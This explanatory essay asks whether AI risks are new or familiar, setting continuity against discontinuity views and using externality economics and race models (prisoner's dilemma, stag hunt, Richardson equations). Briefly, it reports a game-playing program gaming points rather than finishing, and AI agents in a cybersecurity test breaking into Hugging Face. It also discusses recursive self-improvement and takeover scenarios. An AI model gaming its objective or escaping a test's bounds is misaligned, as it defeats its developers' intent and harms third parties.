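# Are the risks of AI new, or familiar problems of races and unpaid harm?

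## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that do work that would take intelligence in a person, and the field that builds them. AI has brought harm along with its benefits, as cars, electricity and the internet did, and researchers disagree about how much we can learn from those earlier cases. Some think societies have faced these risks before. In their view, firms skimp on safety when rivals press them, other people bear the damage, and governments eventually write rules that make the firms pay for it. American steamboats, coal mines and meatpacking plants all went through something like this. Others think that AI, or at least the most capable AI, doesn't fit this pattern, and that a government relying on the old examples will act too late or with the wrong tools. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, phrased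 the question as "Is artificial intelligence normal?"

On the *continuity view*, AI's risks are of kinds already known from earlier technologies, and societies can handle them by adapting known remedies. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for this view. On the *discontinuity view*, advanced AI brings at least one risk for which earlier technologies and their remedies are a poor guide.

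The choice between these views affects much of AI policy. A government that accepts the continuity view will mostly extend the inspections, product standards and lawsuits it already has. One that accepts the discontinuity view may want a say in which AI models companies can release, or even train. Either approach could be a serious mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic controls would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be ordinary, while their critics worry that, under light controls, a disaster could leave no chance to tighten them afterwards.

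### Narrow and general AI

Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of AI is meant. *Narrow AI* is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The economist Wim Naudé (2019), in *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, gives the example of a program that estimates the best next move in the board game Go and can do nothing else. *General AI* is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level or above. Some writers define it more strictly, as a single system that can perform every economically valuable task. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the set of valuable tasks keeps changing, because people shift to new work as machines take over the old, and the new work then becomes the valuable kind.

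Today's leading models are general, so the same model can write software, answer a legal question and work through a proof. They also increasingly work as *agents*, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step.

A common yardstick for this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the "50% time horizon": the time that people typically take over tasks which a model completes half of the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's original chart had the horizon doubling every four months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, brought the measurements up to date. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the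 old ones, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it found some abilities still growing exponentially. (A horizon measures how long the work would take a skilled person. The model may need far less time, and at its horizon it still fails every second attempt.)

Models perform worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So they can do a wide range of tasks, but not equally well, and anyone who says that only "general AI" poses a particular risk has to say which abilities that risk requires.

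### Four sources of risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, write that most analysts at the time divided the risks into accidents and misuse. An *accident* is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. *Misuse* is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, for instance to forge a politician's voice or write thousands of fraudulent emails.

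*Misalignment* is an AI system acting against the intentions of its developer or user, without anyone meaning it to. Under the older division it would count as an accident, but Narayanan and Kapoor separate the two. In an accident something fails, whereas a misaligned system works as its makers designed it or as its user commanded, but the design or command did not capture what those people wanted. They mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It kept circling one area, hitting the same targets, and never went on to the finish line. The serious worry is about a far more capable system with access to money, computer networks or machinery.

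The remaining source is *competitive pressure*, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat as a "structural" risk. Their example is the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident if judged by its last step, but better sensors would not have prevented it, because the sensors had worked. Competitive pressure mostly causes harm by making accidents, misuse or misalignment more likely, so a regulator who looks only at the last step before the harm will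 miss it.

### Three things that "unique" can mean

People who call AI's risks unique may mean that the harm is new, that its cause is new, or that the remedies must be new. People often make these claims together, but one can be true when another is false.

"AI psychosis" is the popular name for delusions that some users develop or deepen in long conversations with chatbots. The harm is new, at least in form, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) counts it among the effects that surprised most observers. The cause is more familiar. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, or telling users what they would like to hear, and companies sold flattering products long before chatbots existed. The harm doesn't require a new kind of remedy either, since a company can change its product and a court or regulator can press it to do so.

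A break-in in July 2026 shows that an old harm can have a new cause. AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Intrusions are as old as computer networks, but normally a person who wants to get in is behind them. This time the intruders were supposedly isolated AI agents. Whether that calls for a new kind of defence is a separate question. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued more than a year earlier that defences against human attackers, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, would also protect against misaligned systems.

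How new the cause looks depends partly on how abstractly one describes it. Dafoe, in *AI Governance* (2022), compares the control of AI with the control of corporations, armies and political parties, which are also powerful and can escape the control of the people they are meant to serve. The comparison makes misalignment more familiar, but it isn't especially reassuring, because societies have only patchwork solutions for these older cases, and those solutions sometimes fail badly.

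Some people also want new remedies for old harms with old causes. A criminal who uses an AI model to find a hole in a hospital's software, for example, is committing a familiar crime. Yet Thompson concluded from such dangers that AI is abnormal, and wrote that treating it as abnormal would compel the government to stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* by listing three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm that no one has yet demonstrated, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention can have one of these features without the others, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

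Kapoor and Narayanan contrast two strategies. *Nonproliferation* means preventing harm by limiting who may build or obtain a dangerous capability. *Resilience* is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They note that when the internet made self-spreading malware possible, the lasting answer was to patch software faster, improve browsers and operating systems, and pay people who reported flaws, rather than close the internet. But extraordinary remedies have been used before, too. States built a treaty and inspection system to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the US government put export controls on encryption software, which it later rolled back. So a remedy can be extraordinary for the software industry and still have precedents elsewhere.

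People hold these claims in unexpected combinations. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay against Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their label but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. Its reason is nearly the opposite of theirs. It argues that AI is so unlike earlier technologies that a country cannot safely slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. The essay also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change, but denies that this makes AI normal.

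Of the three claims, the one about remedies matters most in deciding whether AI's risks are new or familiar. New technologies produce new harms all the time, so surprising harms from chatbots do not by themselves show that the usual ways of dealing with dangerous products will fail.

### Where the argument came from

For a long time the two sides hardly spoke to each other. Economists studied AI as the latest *general-purpose technology*, one that, like electricity, is used in most of the economy. They asked about jobs, inequality, monopoly and other market failures. Naudé, surveying that literature in 2019, remarked that economists had not yet engaged much with the fear that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The best-known writers on that fear, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote about *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and the difficulty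 of making such a system do what its designers intend. Naudé contrasted them with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who held that AI is "like any other technology" in that people develop it step by step, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety.

Naudé's view was closer to Pinker's, but his reasons have not held up well. He thought that the AI of 2019 was narrow and unlikely to lead to general AI, that progress was slowing, and that another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall, might be coming. His argument about races has held up better. He argued that a race for general AI can do damage even if nobody ever builds it, because governments and firms that believe the winner will take everything may cut corners on the AI they have now. The remedies he took from an economic model are familiar policy tools: tax AI, reduce the number of competing teams, and have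 governments commission the technology themselves so that they can write safety limits into the contract.

Dafoe later tried to bring the two literatures together. He writes that AI, as a general-purpose technology, will disrupt old ways of working, shift wealth and power, and have both military and civilian uses, and that these implications "are not novel to AI". He also lists alignment and control among the extreme risks, and considers competition between great powers to be among the hardest things to govern.

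The dispute took its present shape in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon reaches superintelligence. Two weeks later, by coincidence, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its effects to unfold over decades, and set military AI aside as needing separate treatment. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander put great weight on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the main obstacles to powerful AI systems lie outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote they conceded that they were more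 likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. By July 2026 this concession appeared in the main text of *What will be left for us to work on?*, where Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gives recursive self-improvement as an example.

That condition soon became a live issue. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, traces the public alarm of September 2026 to the Hugging Face break-in and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks the panic and the utopian hype both rest on broken metaphors. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.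 In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and the evidence METR saw often had several plausible readings. A doubled pace is also far from a runaway process. Still, AI now contributes measurably to its own development, which was not true of the dynamo or the motor car.

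### Three positions and four disagreements

There are three positions in this dispute. The continuity view is that AI's risks are ordinary however capable AI becomes. A more cautious position is that they are ordinary while AI stays narrow, and that any wholly new challenge would come from systems that are general and act on their own. The discontinuity view is that advanced AI differs in kind from earlier technologies in at least one way that matters for safety. Nearly all the AI in use when Naudé wrote was narrow, so its risks would have been ordinary under the cautious position. That applies to much less AI now that the leading models are general.

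The positions part on four questions of fact:

- Does a shared danger slow a race between AI firms? A firm that might perish in its own disaster has a reason to be careful, but perhaps not a strong enough one.
- Can the law make AI developers bear the cost of a catastrophe, when the damage could exceed everything they own?
- Can countries restrain AI while they compete with each other, given that no authority stands above them?
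- Does harm come slowly enough to learn from? Regulators of steamboats and aircraft learned from wrecks, and that works only if the early wrecks are small enough to survive.

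## How economics deals with harm that falls on others

When Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake on their self-driving car, they were protecting their own jobs at the risk of other people's lives. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*, meaning a harm or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Because of externalities, a sensible, law-abiding firm may still do more damage than its work is worth. Most of the remedies that the continuity view relies on are ways of dealing with externalities.

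The idea owes most to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. Pigou compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to society as a whole. Factory smoke damaged buildings and vegetables and made townspeople spend more on washing and artificial light, but the factory's accounts included none of these costs. Some externalities are benefits, as when a lighthouse helps ships that pay no toll or scientific research helps people who didn't pay for it. Left to themselves, people therefore do too much that harms others and too little that helps them.

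Pigou saw that a buyer and a seller can't solve the problem by rewriting their contract, because the person harmed isn't a party to it. But the state can step in, and he thought its most obvious tools were taxes and subsidies.

### A firm that could cause an accident

Suppose a firm's work might cause an accident that would cost its neighbours 1,000. The firm can spend 0, 20 or 60 on safety.

| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to others | Total expected cost |
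|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 4% | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 2% | 20 | 80 |

The *expected harm* is the chance of the accident multiplied by the damage, which is the average loss if the same situation came up many times. The total cost to everyone is the expected harm plus the safety spending, and it is lowest when the firm spends 20.

Spending 60 instead of 20 would be safer, since it would halve the remaining risk, but it would cost another 40 and prevent only 20 of expected harm. Steven Shavell (2002) works through a table of the same form in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* and gives the general rule that the best level of care *x* is the one that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and *h* is the resulting harm. At the best level, one more unit of spending would reduce expected harm by exactly one unit.

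The firm, however, bears only the cost of the safety measures. If the accident would do no damage to the firm itself, and its managers care only about money, they will spend nothing, saving 20 and leaving their neighbours worse off by 60. *Internalising* the harm means making the decision-maker bear a cost that would otherwise fall on others, and there are several ways to do it.

### Taxing the risk

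A *Pigouvian tax* charges for an activity according to the harm that one more unit of it does to others. Pigou mentions special taxes on alcohol, and Britain's petrol duty, which helped to pay for the roads that cars wore out. In the example, the government would charge the firm its expected harm: 100 if it spends nothing on safety, 40 if it spends 20, and 20 if it spends 60. The firm's total costs are then 100, 60 and 80, the same as society's, so it spends 20 because that costs it the least.

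A tax on risk is hard to calculate because the government has to estimate, before any accident, how likely one is at each level of care, and then check which level the firm has chosen. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2010) assumes this will usually be impractical. For example, the danger from an oil tanker depends on the strength of its hull, the training of its crew, whether a pilot boat guides it into port, and what lies along the coast, but a workable tax might depend only on how much oil it carries.

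A tax like that doesn't reward care. If the government charges the firm a flat 100 for operating, its costs are 100, 120 and 160 with safety spending of 0, 20 and 60, so it goes back to spending nothing on safety. The tax will still close firms whose work is worth less than the damage they do. But it will also close a firm that earns 80, even though 20 of safety spending would have brought that firm's total cost to 60 and made it worth keeping. Taxes make more sense for air pollution, where one factory's tonne of smoke may do about as much harm as another's and victims can rarely prove whose smoke they breathed.

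### Making the firm pay afterwards

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate those one has harmed. Under *strict liability* the firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. It can expect to pay 100, 40 or 20 on average, depending on its safety spending, so it chooses 20, as it would under a well-designed tax. The court only has to measure the loss after it happens, without estimating the chance of an accident. The firm's managers, who know their business best, can work out which precautions are worth buying.

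The more common rule is *negligence*, under which the firm pays for harm only if it took less than "due care". If the court sets due care at 20, the firm spends 20 to avoid the 100 in damages it would expect to pay if it spent nothing. According to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Negligence is harder for a court to apply, because the judge has to know what the precautions cost and how well they work. Courts also tend to overlook precautions they can't observe. For example, they may be able to establish a driver's speed but not how often the driver looked in the mirror. Shavell finds research especially hard to judge, since a court would have to decide whether a study the firm never did would have been worth doing, given what people knew at the time. A firm may also avoid looking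 into a danger because its first findings could become evidence against it. This is a drawback of negligence for an industry like AI, in which much of the safety work is research.

The negligence rule also lets too much risky work go ahead. A firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it will carry on even if the work earns it 50 and costs society 60. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for those accidents too, so it would stop.

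All of this assumes that victims sue and win. If they do so only half the time, a strictly liable firm faces costs of 50, 40 and 70, and it still spends 20. If they do so only a quarter of the time, its costs are 25, 30 and 65, and it spends nothing. The firm stops spending when victims win less than one time in three. A court can correct for this by raising the damages. If only one injurer in four pays, each one who does should pay four times the harm, or 4,000 here. That helps only if the firm has 4,000. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive.

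### Safety standards, and Shavell's four criteria

Instead of relying on incentives, a regulator can order the firm to spend 20, or more realistically to install the equipment that 20 would buy. This kind of *safety standard* works even if nobody could later trace an accident to the firm or collect damages. But the regulator has to find the right level of care, which may differ from firm to firm.

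Suppose a regulator oversees two firms and can't tell them apart. An accident at one would cost 200, and an accident at the other would cost 3,000. Their safety options are the same as before. For the average harm, 1,600, the best spending is 20, so the regulator orders both to spend 20. But the first firm should spend nothing, and the second should spend 60. Full liability would lead each firm to spend the right amount, because each would act on what it knows about itself.

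Shavell (1983) proves the general version of this in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* and concludes that it is often best to use both lawsuits and a standard. The standard sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms above it. The minimum can then be lower than it would need to be without lawsuits. But if firms can nearly always escape paying, lawsuits add nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard.

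Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four criteria for choosing between them:

- Who knows more about the risk? Liability is better if the firms do, and regulation may be better if the government does.
- Could the injurer pay for all of the harm? If not, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, which favours regulation.
- Might the injurer escape a lawsuit? This also favours regulation. It is a common problem with damage to health or the environment, which may be thinly spread or hard to trace.
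- What does each system cost to run? Courts have work to do only when harm occurs, while inspectors need paying every year.

He finds existing law broadly sensible by these criteria, because it leaves ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and puts more direct controls on serious hazards to health and the environment. AI is a harder case because the criteria conflict. Developers know more about their own models than any government does, which favours liability, but a large enough disaster would cost more than they could pay, which favours regulation.

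### Setting a price or setting a limit

A government can also decide how much total risk to accept and let firms trade the right to create it. With 100 firms like the one in the example, it could issue 400 *tradable permits*, each allowing a one-percentage-point chance of an accident, for an average risk of 4%. A firm that spends nothing on safety needs ten permits, one that spends 20 needs four, and one that spends 60 needs two. If permits sell for 10 each, the firm's total cost is again 100, 60 or 80.

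With tradable permits, the regulator has to measure how much risk each firm creates, but it doesn't need to know what safety costs each of them. Firms that can reduce their risk cheaply will do so and sell their spare permits to firms that can't. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits may be more efficient than trading when less of one thing the government regulates doesn't fully make up for more of another.

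Permits fix the amount of risk and let the market set its price, while a tax fixes the price and lets firms choose the amount. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which is better. Both require the same information, and a government that knew all the costs and benefits could reach the same result with either. The choice matters because the government doesn't know everything and, in particular, can misjudge the cost of safety.

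Suppose the government taxes the single firm from the earlier example 10 for each percentage point of risk. Precautions expected to cost 20 then turn out to cost 70, and those expected to cost 60 turn out to cost 110. Including the tax, the firm's options now cost 100 with no precautions, 110 with the cheaper ones and 130 with the more expensive ones. The firm pays the tax and spends nothing on safety, which is the best outcome in the new circumstances. Under a limit of 4%, it would have had to spend the 70, for a total cost of 110. The tax works better here because the firm can respond to the unexpected rise in costs.

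But this holds only if each percentage point of risk is as bad as the next. Suppose instead that all 100 firms are in one town, whose hospital can treat the victims of only a few accidents at a time. If safety turns out to be expensive, firms will pay the tax and take the risk, and on a bad day the hospital will have to turn people away. A limit on risk would cost the firms more than the government had planned, but it would hold down the number of accidents.

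Weitzman's rule covers both cases. A limit is better than a price if, as safety increases, the benefit of a little more safety changes faster than the cost of a little more safety. For small errors, he calculates the advantage of a price over a limit as

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures how far off the government's estimate of the extra cost is likely to be. C″, which is positive, is the rate at which the cost of each further unit of safety rises. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of each further unit changes, and it is normally negative because the first precautions do the most good. If every unit of safety is equally valuable, B″ is zero and a price works better. If there is a sharp threshold, as at the hospital, B″ is large and negative and a limit works better. If the government makes no errors, σ² is zero and the two work equally well.

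Weitzman suspected that prices go disastrously wrong more often than limits do. He gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, which nobody would organize by announcing a price for flights and relying on enough planes to come. A price becomes more attractive when there are many independent producers, because those who can do the job cheaply will do more of it. Practical matters can also settle the choice. It is very hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment.

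For AI, the choice between a price and a firm limit depends partly on how the harm grows. Twice as many fraudulent emails do roughly twice as much damage, so a price might work well for them. If some kinds of AI accident are tolerable up to a point and ruinous beyond it, the case for a firm limit is much stronger.

### Telling the buyers

*Disclosure* means a firm tells buyers about the risks of its product, and *certification* means an independent body vouches for the product. Both work through the firm's customers, so suppose the accident would hurt them rather than the neighbours. Customers who understand the risk will treat the expected harm as part of the price. They will want a discount of 100 from a firm that spends nothing on safety, but only 40 from one that spends 20, so the firm will spend 20 without any tax or lawsuit.

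Shavell makes the same argument about water heaters that might burst. If buyers can't tell one firm's heaters from another's, no firm gains by making a safer one, and safety spending falls back to zero. He expects people to judge the risks of hammers and bicycles fairly well, and those of cars, drugs and machines much less well. Firms have little reason to advertise their own dangers. Independent testers may not earn enough to test properly, because their customers can share the results for free.

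This is a reason for the government to require disclosure or to support certification. It wouldn't have to decide how safe the product should be, but somebody would have to check that the firm's statements are true. But information does very little to protect bystanders. A chemical plant's customers may know that it could poison the valley and still buy from it if they live somewhere else.

### Leaving it to the parties

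Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disagreed with the tradition that followed Pigou. Economists usually recommended making the polluter liable, taxing the pollution, or moving the factory away from people's homes. Coase thought these remedies often led to bad results. He complained that economists asked only how to restrain the person who does the harm. Stopping a factory's smoke helps the neighbours but harms the factory and its customers.

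His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. A herd of two destroys $3 worth of crops a year and a herd of three destroys $6 worth, so the third animal does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, keeping the third animal costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will be willing to pay him up to $3 to keep only two, which the rancher gives up if he keeps the third. Either way the third animal costs him $3, and he will keep it only if it earns more than that plus his other costs.

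Economists now call the general result the *Coase theorem*. If legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the most valuable outcome whichever of them the law favours, and the law will determine only who pays whom. In the accident example, the neighbours gain 60 if the firm spends 20 on safety, so they can offer it 30 to do so and both sides will be better off. They won't pay for the more thorough precautions, which would cost another 40 and save them only 20.

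The government has little to do here beyond making the rights clear. The parties have to find each other, understand the risk, agree on terms, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Suppose the 1,000 of damage would be split evenly among 1,000 neighbours. The cheaper precautions are worth only 0.06 to each of them, less than the price of a stamp, and each would rather let the others contribute.

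Coase knew this. He called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", and he thought government regulation might do better when many people were involved, as with smoke. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* notes that economists were attracted to the first four sections of his article, which fill less than eight of its forty-four pages, and took less interest in the rest. Coase did believe that economists overrated regulation, but his advice was to compare how markets, firms and governments perform in practice, and to consider doing nothing as well. His work gives little support to anyone who expects private deals to take care of AI's harms. A powerful AI system could hurt millions of people, and most of them would not know they had anything to bargain about.

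### The conditions behind the method

The instruments work well in this example partly because it is simple. In practice, using them to internalise harm depends on four conditions, although not every instrument needs all four.

- Someone can trace the harm to whoever caused it. If people near a polluting factory develop cancer, the factory should pay only for the cases it caused, and it may be impossible to say which those are. This is mainly a problem for liability. A tax or a standard can work without tracing each injury, as long as the authority knows that the activity is harmful.
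- Someone can estimate the size of the harm. A court can wait and measure it, but a tax or a standard needs a figure in advance. If the government believed that the accident would cost 300 rather than 1,000, it would set the tax at 30, 12 or 6, and the firm would spend nothing on safety.
- The injurer can pay. A firm that owns less than about 333 will also spend nothing under strict liability, because it can't lose more than it has. A tax on expected harm is a much smaller bill, and a standard doesn't depend on anyone paying damages.
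- The authority reaches everyone who can cause the harm. Otherwise a strict rule may only move the risky work to a rival whom the rule doesn't cover, perhaps in another country, while the people at risk remain exactly where they were.

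## How economics explains races that sacrifice safety

The firm in the accident example had no competitors, so it could set its safety spending based only on its own costs. Most firms have competitors. A month of extra testing may let a rival launch first, and then the careful firm has paid for safety and lost the market.

People use the word "race" for several situations. In an *arms race*, strictly speaking, rival states build up weapons against each other, which can waste money and may end in war. In a *patent race*, firms compete to be first with an invention, which can waste research effort. In a *race to the bottom*, each competitor lowers its safety standards because its rivals might lower theirs. Only a race to the bottom involves safety by definition, but the other two can easily turn into one.

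### States that arm against each other

When a state buys weapons for its own defence, its neighbours become less safe, so they buy weapons too, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. Before the First World War, for example, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, so every ship those navies built gave Britain a reason to build another.

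Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during that war, described the process with two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", meaning how much the expense of a country's existing arms slows its further arming. The constants g and h are grievances, which make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

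Suppose that both countries have a grievance of 10 and a fatigue rate of 1. If each reacts to the other's arms with a strength of 0.5, they stop arming when both reach 20, because the rival's arms then add 10 a year, grievance adds 10 and fatigue takes away 20. If they react with a strength of 1.5, each is still adding 20 a year when both reach 20, and 30 a year when both reach 40. The build-up keeps getting faster until something outside the equations, such as war or bankruptcy, ends it. Two countries settle down if the product of their reaction strengths is smaller than the product of their fatigue rates. Three countries can be unstable as a group even if each pair would be stable on its own.

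Nobody in Richardson's model makes a decision. He wrote that its equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

The evidence for Richardson's equations is fairly weak. Military spending by the two European alliances grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, which Richardson took as support. But as Smith points out, spending could grow in the same way if each country's own arms industry and military were pushing it up, without reacting to the enemy. Later statistical work has found little sign of stable equations of this type. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Fast growth on both sides therefore doesn't prove that two rivals are in an arms race, and the same is true of companies or governments spending heavily on AI.

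### Firms racing for a prize

Unlike an arms race, a race for a patent ends when someone wins. Suppose a new drug would be worth 100 to whoever patents it, and a laboratory costs 30 and has an even chance of finding it. One laboratory has an expected profit of 20. A second one, working independently, raises the chance that somebody finds the drug from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth 25, but the second laboratory costs 30, so the two firms together would be better off without it.

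The second firm will build it anyway. If a coin toss decides who gets the patent when both succeed, that firm wins 37.5% of the time and makes an average profit of 7.5. Of the 37.5 it expects to win, 12.5 comes from the first firm, whose chance of winning has fallen. This loss is an externality, although it falls on a competitor rather than a bystander.

The economist Glenn Loury modeled a general version in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). Identical firms each pay for research at the start, and a firm that pays more is likely to make the discovery sooner. Each spends more than is best for the group because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances. Too many firms also join the race. As their number grows, each spends less, but total spending rises and the discovery comes earlier. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), Dasgupta and Stiglitz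 likewise found that competition can lead firms to do more research than is best for society, and to do it too fast. They also found that firms may take too little risk, but by risk they meant the uncertainty of research, not danger to the public.

These models show that firms can spend too much, not that they always do. If the drug were worth 150 to the public and the patent still paid only 100, the second laboratory would add 37.5 of value at a cost of 30, so society should want it. Loury set this difference between public and private value aside. Other results depend on the models' details. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985), a doctoral thesis that compares the main models, shows that more competition makes each firm do less research if it pays for everything at the start, but work faster if it pays as it goes.

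Vickers also studied races with several stages, in which two firms can see who is ahead. The firms compete hardest when they are nearly level, and both ease off once one has a clear lead. The same happens in some models of races where speed is dangerous.

### A race to the bottom between two firms

Suppose two firms are developing the same risky product, and each can be careful or go fast. The table gives the value of each outcome to firm A and firm B.

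| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A goes fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. So A should go fast whatever it expects B to do. B is in the same position, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. This can happen even if neither firm is greedy or badly informed, and even if they agree completely about the danger.

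A promise to be careful doesn't help, because a firm that believes its rival's promise gains 1 by breaking its own. A government fine of 2 for going fast does help. A firm that goes fast then gets 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a fast one, while a careful firm still gets 3 and 1. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, so both firms are careful and neither pays the fine.

Any fine above 1 would have worked, because speed never raises a firm's payoff by more than 1. But a fine of 2 also equals the harm that one firm's speed does to the other, whose payoff falls either from 3 to 1 or from 4 to 2. It is therefore a Pigouvian tax on the harm that the firms do to each other. If their speed also endangers the public, whose losses aren't in the table, the tax should be higher.

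Firms that compete repeatedly may stay careful without a fine. Suppose each firm is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast in every later round. A firm that goes fast first gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so it does better to be careful if the chance of another round is always above one half. Repetition can therefore help keep airlines careful, since they compete every year, but it doesn't help when firms believe that whoever wins the current round will end the contest.

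The incentives change if a firm that goes fast against a careful rival gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product or because an accident would hurt the firm itself. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B goes fast, A still prefers to go fast, since 2 is more than 1. Each firm wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to be careful. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or a stag hunt.

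In this game a firm should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two thirds. Assurance from an inspector both firms trust, or from seeing each other's test results, may therefore be enough to make both careful. A small fine also helps. With a fine of only 0.5, a chance of just over one third is enough. Assurance matters most where nobody can fine both sides, as between the United States and China.

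If the result when both go fast also fell, from 2 to 0.5, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither side would have a reason to race. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of AI, thinks AI could be like this. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an essay for TIME, she argued that one side can hope to win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but someone may start to run because he thinks a less careful neighbour is about to.

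*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) accepts as a fair objection that AI companies are racing and say so, but still denies that going fast is clearly in even their own selfish interest. People can race by mistake, or because their own payoffs differ from everyone else's. Grace observed in an earlier essay that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most of us but a great deal to the two companies' researchers and investors.

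### A race to build the first powerful AI

The two-firm game has only two levels of care and no explicit chance of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, with more levels of care and an explicit chance of disaster.

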